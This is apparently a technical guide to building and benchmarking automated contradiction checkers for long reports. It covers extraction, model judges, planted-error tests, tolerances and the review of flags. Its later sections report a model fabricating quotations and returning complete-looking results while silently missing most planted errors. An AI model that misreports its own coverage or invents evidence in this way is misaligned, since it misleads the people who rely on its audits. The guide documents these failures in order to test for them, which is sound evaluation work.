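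Irony can cause extraction errors. When the scanners arrive three days late and Anna Berg says "Punctual as ever", an extractor may record that they arrived on time. A model judge can read the remark in context, but can also misread it. For example, models that looked for continuity errors in stories mistook a character's bluff for a contradiction.

The judge also detects contradictions less reliably as texts get longer. In the financial benchmark, the best model's F1 score was about 60% for industry research reports, which are short, and 9.5% for bond prospectuses, which were among the longest documents. The documents also differed in type, so length may not explain the whole difference.

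### Costs

In the astrophysics test, Skepthical cost $2.41 per paper and took about 24 minutes. Claude Code with the detailed prompt cost an estimated $1.73 and took 8.7 minutes. A single reading with the same prompt cost $0.55 on average and took about two minutes. Skepthical's price includes downloading cited papers and checking equations, so a system that checked only dates and numbers should be cheaper.

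A rough calculation for the archive report shows what drives the cost. Suppose its forty pages contain 27,000 tokens and yield 400 records of 60 tokens each, and that writing a token costs five times as much as reading one. Comparing two records takes 150 input tokens and 5 output tokens.

| Method | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost, in tokens read |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading, short answer | 27,000 | 1,000 | 32,000 |
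| One reading, with 20,000 tokens of reasoning | 27,000 | 21,000 | 132,000 |
| One extraction, checks in code | 27,000 | 24,000 | 147,000 |
| Extraction, then a model compares pairs within 40 groups of ten | 297,000 | 33,000 | 462,000 |
| Extraction, then a model compares all pairs | 11,997,000 | 423,000 | 14,112,000 |

The checks cost almost nothing, but extraction costs more because the model has to write out every record. A single extraction costs over four times as much as a reading with a short answer, and about as much as one with a lot of reasoning. Extraction is worthwhile when someone reruns the checks many times, for example while revising a report. Having a model compare all pairs of statements costs about 440 times as much as the simplest reading, and still misses conflicts that only appear when three statements are combined.

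The calculation leaves out the work of writing the rules, which is easier to justify for a thousand similar reports than for one. It is also based on a single extractor, and adding a second would roughly double the extraction cost.

Splitting up the judge's task does not clearly reduce the work either. He et al. compared ways of prompting five smaller models. When the models read the whole document and looked for all 15 types of error at once, average recall was 28.5% and precision 36.9%. Looking for one type at a time, which takes 15 readings, raised recall to 36.7% but lowered precision to 15.8%, so more than five in six flags were wrong. Showing the models one chunk at a time, with all the error types, had almost the same effect on recall and precision.

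### Combining them

In astrophysics, Skepthical and Claude Code with the detailed prompt missed largely different number errors. Of the 45 errors, Skepthical missed 9 and Claude Code missed 4. The correlation between their detections was about 0.04, which implies that both missed exactly one of the same errors.

| Rule for combining the two reviews | Number errors found, of 45 |
|---|---|
| Skepthical alone | 36 |
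| Claude Code alone | 41 |
| Accept a finding from either | 44 |
| Accept only what both found | 33 |

Running both and reviewing every flag would therefore miss fewer errors than using either alone, but it would cost about $4.14 per paper and produce both sets of false alarms. It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from using different methods, because a second run of the same system might also find some errors the first run missed.

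The two methods can also pass work to each other. Code can list the passages that produced no records in extraction, and the judge can read those passages, the dialogue and anything about motives with particular care. Code can also recalculate any sum the judge flags as wrong, as described in the section on quantities.

If the judge finds a date that the extractor missed, such as the delivery on 17 April, that date should go into the table like any other record. The code can then test it against every other date in the report, which the judge probably did not do. It helps if the judge reads the text before it gets the code's results, because a model that has been shown that every check passed may read less critically.

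Letting a model dismiss flags is riskier. Tan and colleagues tried this by using another GPT-4o call to pick out the inconsistent sentences from those that earlier calls had quoted. It discarded 9% of the planted sentences that the earlier calls had found in ContraDoc, and 34% of those found in the joined documents. The prompt contained only the quoted sentences and not the document, so the model couldn't look up the facts they conflicted with. A model that reviews flags should therefore see the surrounding pages, and letting it rank doubtful flags lower is safer than letting it delete them.

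The same team found a way to keep a judge from stopping too early. Their program deletes the sentences the model has quoted, asks about the rest of the document, and repeats this until the model reports no more contradictions. Without the second call that picks sentences, this method raised the share of ContraDoc documents in which GPT-4o quoted the planted sentence from 53.6% to 63.4%. It required about three extra calls and left a reviewer with over six sentences to read per flagged document.

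Deleting a conflicting statement can hide other contradictions, though. If the program removes the handover on 2 April because it conflicts with the six weeks of work, the delivery on 17 April no longer conflicts with anything. A checker that keeps records can instead leave the text intact, give the judge a list of the conflicts it has already found, and instruct the judge to look for others.

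## Testing a checker before relying on it

ConStory-Checker found 55% of the errors planted in stories, and Skepthical found 80% of the number errors planted in astrophysics papers. Neither figure predicts how well a checker will do on other kinds of text, such as forty-page reports about archives. Anyone who wants to rely on a checker has to test it on the kind of text it will check, written by the same model and about as long.

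### Planting the errors

The test has five steps:

1. Collect texts from the intended use and keep an unaltered copy of each.
2. Plant errors in other copies, varying the kind of contradiction, the distance between the conflicting statements and the severity.
3. Confirm that each planted error really creates a contradiction.
4. Run the whole checker on all the copies.
5. Measure recall on the planted errors and count the false flags on the unaltered copies.

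Five kinds of contradiction, three distances and three severities make 45 combinations. With ten errors for each combination, the test needs 450 errors. Ten errors are too few to judge any one combination, because a checker that finds six of them could have a true recall anywhere from 31% to 83%. But the test has 90 errors for each kind of contradiction, and a measured recall of 60% on 90 errors is accurate to within about ten percentage points.

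Code can do part of the third step. Zubeldia and colleagues accepted an edit only if the text to be replaced occurred exactly once in the paper and the edit changed it. This check doesn't show that the new text contradicts anything, so a person should read at least a sample. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) reports that its team read 40 of the planted errors and judged 33 valid, five ambiguous and two not errors. A perfect checker could score as little as 82.5% on such a set.

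The simplest error to plant is a number changed in only one of the places where it appears. For example, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) changes a 2.25-fold speed-up in an abstract to 2.5-fold and leaves the results section unchanged. However, *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) reports that its first 100 errors, planted in psychology papers, were too basic to be a useful test, and that harder ones required deleting text. If a report names both Anna Berg and Daniel Osei as project lead, and page 20 explains that Osei took over from Berg, deleting that explanation creates a contradiction without adding any odd wording for a model to notice.

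Each planted error should have a consistent twin that looks almost the same. A twin for the archive report's early handover could say that the city had *planned* the handover for 2 April. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested whether models notice that an answer cites an internet standard after a newer one has replaced it. For every wrong answer, they wrote a correct one that cited the same standard for an earlier date, when it was still in force. In a pilot, these twins showed that one model objected to almost every old standard, whatever the date. The study also counted an error as caught only if the model gave the right reason. Similarly, a contradiction checker's flag should count only if it points to the statements that actually conflict.

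As with FlawedFictions, someone has to check each flag on the unaltered copies before counting it as false. This is harder than scoring the planted errors, which have an answer key. In the benchmark by Zubeldia and colleagues, the correlation between pairs of model judges was at least 0.90 when they decided whether a review had found a planted error, but only 0.32 to 0.58 when they decided whether a general criticism of an unaltered paper was justified. People's time is therefore best spent on the unaltered copies. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measures precision by having people check flags on 60 published papers, and measures recall with planted errors.

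### Finding the step that failed

Because the tester knows where each planted value is, code can look up its record and find the first step that went wrong. The results for 100 planted errors might look like this (the figures are invented):

| What happened | Errors |
|---|---|
| A value was missing from the records or wrong | 22 |
| The values were right, but linking went wrong | 9 |
| No rule compared the values | 8 |
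| The difference was within the tolerance | 1 |
| The checker flagged the contradiction | 60 |

Better rules and tolerances could catch at most nine more errors here, and better extraction and linking could catch up to 31 more. The gain from extraction may be smaller, since some of the 22 errors might still be missed at a later step.

It also helps to test the code alone, using records a person has written for a few of the texts. The code should flag every planted error that a rule covers, and any miss is a bug.

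Unreadable output has to count as a failure. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) describes a cybersecurity test that left unreadable answers out of the total. The model Gemma-4 gave only two readable answers to 1,000 questions, but both were correct, which amounts to a perfect score.

### When contradictions are rare

Suppose a report has n = 200 checkable relations, such as totals and pairs of dates, and on average c = 0.4 real contradictions. Extraction errors make the checker wrongly flag a share f = 1% of the relations, and its recall is r = 60%. Its precision is then roughly

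cr / (cr + nf) = 0.24 / (0.24 + 2) ≈ 11%

Even with an error rate of 1%, about eight in nine flags are false. Perfect recall would raise precision only to 17%, because it would not remove the false flags.

Rechecking each flag against its source spans helps much more. If this removes 90% of the false flags and keeps 95% of the true ones, each report is left with 0.2 false flags and 0.228 true ones on average. Precision rises to 53%, and recall falls only from 60% to 57%.

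If each report had five planted contradictions, as in ConStory-Checker's test, the same checker would have 60% precision even without a second look.

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) searched for conflicts in the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour. They extracted 405 rules and gave them to Claude Opus 5 in groups. When asked directly for conflicts, the model reported 221, of which human reviewers accepted three (1.4%). The team then required the model to describe, for each conflict, a situation where both rules apply, argue that no response could satisfy both, and explain why the surrounding text doesn't resolve the conflict. This produced 13 reports, of which the reviewers accepted five (38.5%). Nobody knows how many conflicts the document contains, so the test doesn't measure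 recall.

A second look at the flags needs its own test, because models can be poor at reviewing. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model (LLM) and scoping review* (2025), a model reviewed a table of extracted data that contained deliberate errors. It confirmed nine of ten wrong publication dates as correct and didn't notice that two columns were swapped. The false flags from the unaltered copies and the true flags from the altered ones are good test cases.

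The model should also read the passages before it sees the records. In the main experiment by Shah and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations when it had only the titles, dates and abstracts of the standards. It caught only one when it also had a line from an incomplete register that wrongly listed the old standard as in force. GPT-5.5's count fell from 23 to nine. A model that sees a wrong record may likewise rely on it over the text.

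### FinVerBench

False flags were also the main problem in *FINVERBENCH* (Panda, 2026), which tested whether models can tell consistent financial statements from altered ones. It uses the annual filings of 43 large US companies. A program changes one line item in a company's balance sheet, income statement or cash flow statement, usually by 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20%, up or down at random. This gives 1,942 altered sets of statements, along with the 43 unaltered ones.

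Between March and May 2026, Panda completed 14 model runs on a sample of 62 altered and 43 unaltered sets. Nine runs flagged 95–100% of the unaltered sets. Seven of these flagged every set in the sample, so their precision was 59%, the share of sets that were altered. If one set in a hundred had an error, flagging every set would give a precision of 1%.

Claude Sonnet 4 found all 62 altered sets and raised no false flags. The newer Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 flagged every unaltered set, so a checker needs a new test whenever its model changes, even if the new model is from the same family.

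The false flags rarely came from bad arithmetic. For example, GPT-4.1 added up Cisco's cash, receivables and inventory, got $18.2 billion, and reported a conflict with total current assets of $35.0 billion. The figures differed because the simplified statement left out other current assets, such as prepaid expenses. The prompt had listed this sum as a check, so the prompt may have caused some of the false flags. Panda wrote another version of the prompt with a warning about omitted items, but hasn't yet compared the models with it.

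Code with the same rules made the same mistake. A program with 15 rules that hold exactly in the unaltered statements raised no false flags and found 52.8% of the errors. With 30 rules, including incomplete sums, it found every error but also flagged every unaltered set. Each rule should therefore run on clean copies first, and a rule that flags most of them is probably wrong.

#### What the benchmark measures

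The planted errors were easier to spot than real ones. Raising $532 million by 0.5% gives $534.66 million, which stands out among whole numbers. When Panda rounded the altered values to match the surrounding figures, Claude Sonnet 4's recall fell from 100% to 79%, with no false flags in either case.

Another 119 alterations changed line items missing from the statements shown to the model. Panda labelled these "not enough information" and left them out of the scores. *What the Window Does Not Contain* (2026) describes the same danger in tests that show a model only an excerpt, where a question can seem hard only because the excerpt lacks the evidence needed to answer it.

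Even a visible alteration may not create a contradiction. If someone lowers Cisco's inventory by 5%, the three visible items still add up to less than total current assets, as they did before. Some of the 13 errors that Claude Sonnet 4 missed after rounding may therefore have been impossible to detect by arithmetic.

The number of unaltered texts matters too, because a checker that flags none of n such texts could still have a false-flag rate of up to about 3.84 / (n + 3.84), which is 8.2% for 43 texts. Lowering this limit to 1% takes about 380 texts.

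### Choosing tolerances

Each rule's starting tolerance comes from rounding, and the test texts show whether to change it. In Panda's program with 15 rules, recall fell from 52.8% at a tolerance of 0.01% to 38.6% at 1% and 21.5% at 5%. Widening the tolerance had no benefit because there were no false flags to remove.

A wider tolerance makes sense if most of a rule's false flags come from small differences, such as one day between two ways of counting. It doesn't help when the code links the wrong values, such as one team's budget and the whole project's. That gap may be 70%, and a tolerance wide enough to hide it would also hide most real errors.

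It is best to choose tolerances on half of the texts and measure recall and false flags on the other half. A tolerance chosen to remove the false flags in one set of texts will perform better on that set than on new texts.

### Reviewing flags

A flag should give the reviewer enough to decide without searching the report again:

| Part of the flag | Example from the archive report |
|---|---|
| Passages | page 2: "Work began on 4 March"; page 11: "the work took six weeks"; page 33: "handover of the finished archive on 2 April" |
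| Normalised values | 4 March; 42 days; 2 April |
| Failed rule | start of work + length of work ≤ handover |
| Result | 15 April is 13 days after 2 April |
| Assumption | "the work" on page 11 is the whole job |
| Related statement | page 21 dates the delivery to 17 April |

*DocPrism* (2025), a paper on a tool that compares computer code with its documentation, similarly argues for showing and explaining a conflict. For a long text, the label "inconsistent" alone is of little use, and an automatic correction assumes that the tool can identify which side is wrong. The related statement in the table suggests that 2 April is the mistake, but the reviewer should decide.

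Before anyone reads a flag, code should check that the quotes in it appear in the checked text. Parekh, Pendyala Ravinder and colleagues (*When Auditors Fabricate*, 2026) asked Gemini 3.0 Pro to find planted errors in academic papers, including absurd phrases such as "dolphin choir". In some runs, the model reported a "telepathic squirrel" and other phrases that weren't in any of the papers. An exact-text search would have caught these phrases.

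A person should then review every flag that remains after the second look, because it is rarely clear from the text alone which statement to correct. Flags that depend on an uncertain link or a common-sense rule can go at the end of the list. In the example above, 100 reports produce 224 flags before the second look and about 43 after it. At five minutes per flag, reviewing all 224 would take almost 19 hours, and reviewing the remaining 43 would take less than four. If missing a contradiction would be very harmful, it may be worth reviewing all 224.

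Planting errors is a much quicker way to measure how many real flags the second look wrongly dismisses than reading a sample of the dismissed flags. Only about one of the roughly 181 flags it dismisses is real, so a sample of 50 would most likely contain none.

### Reporting coverage

A checker can fail without its report showing it. In the last part of the test by Parekh and colleagues, Gemini 3.0 Pro found only 4 of 144 planted errors, but it returned tables that looked complete and never reported a problem. These batches had eight papers each, and the model had found 15 of 21 errors in a batch of seven. It had to fetch the papers from the web, and the team acknowledges that it can't tell from the test whether the model was overloaded or failed to open them.

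*Auditing the Audit* (2026) recommends separate counts for items that a test couldn't cover, items whose scoring nobody had validated, and items that failed. For a contradiction checker, a clean result could read like this:

> The checker ran 183 of 200 planned checks and found no contradictions. Twelve checks could not run because a value was missing, and five because a link was uncertain. The records cover 96% of the numbers and dates in the text. The checker did not look for conflicts of motive or character. In tests on similar reports, it found 57% of planted contradictions.

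A reader can use the checker's detection rate to estimate how many contradictions it missed. If contradictions occur independently and average 0.4 per report, 33% of reports contain at least one. A checker that finds 57% of them misses an average of 0.17 per report, so about 16% of the reports in which it finds nothing still contain a contradiction. The true figure is probably higher, because natural contradictions tend to be harder to find than the ones planted to test the checker.
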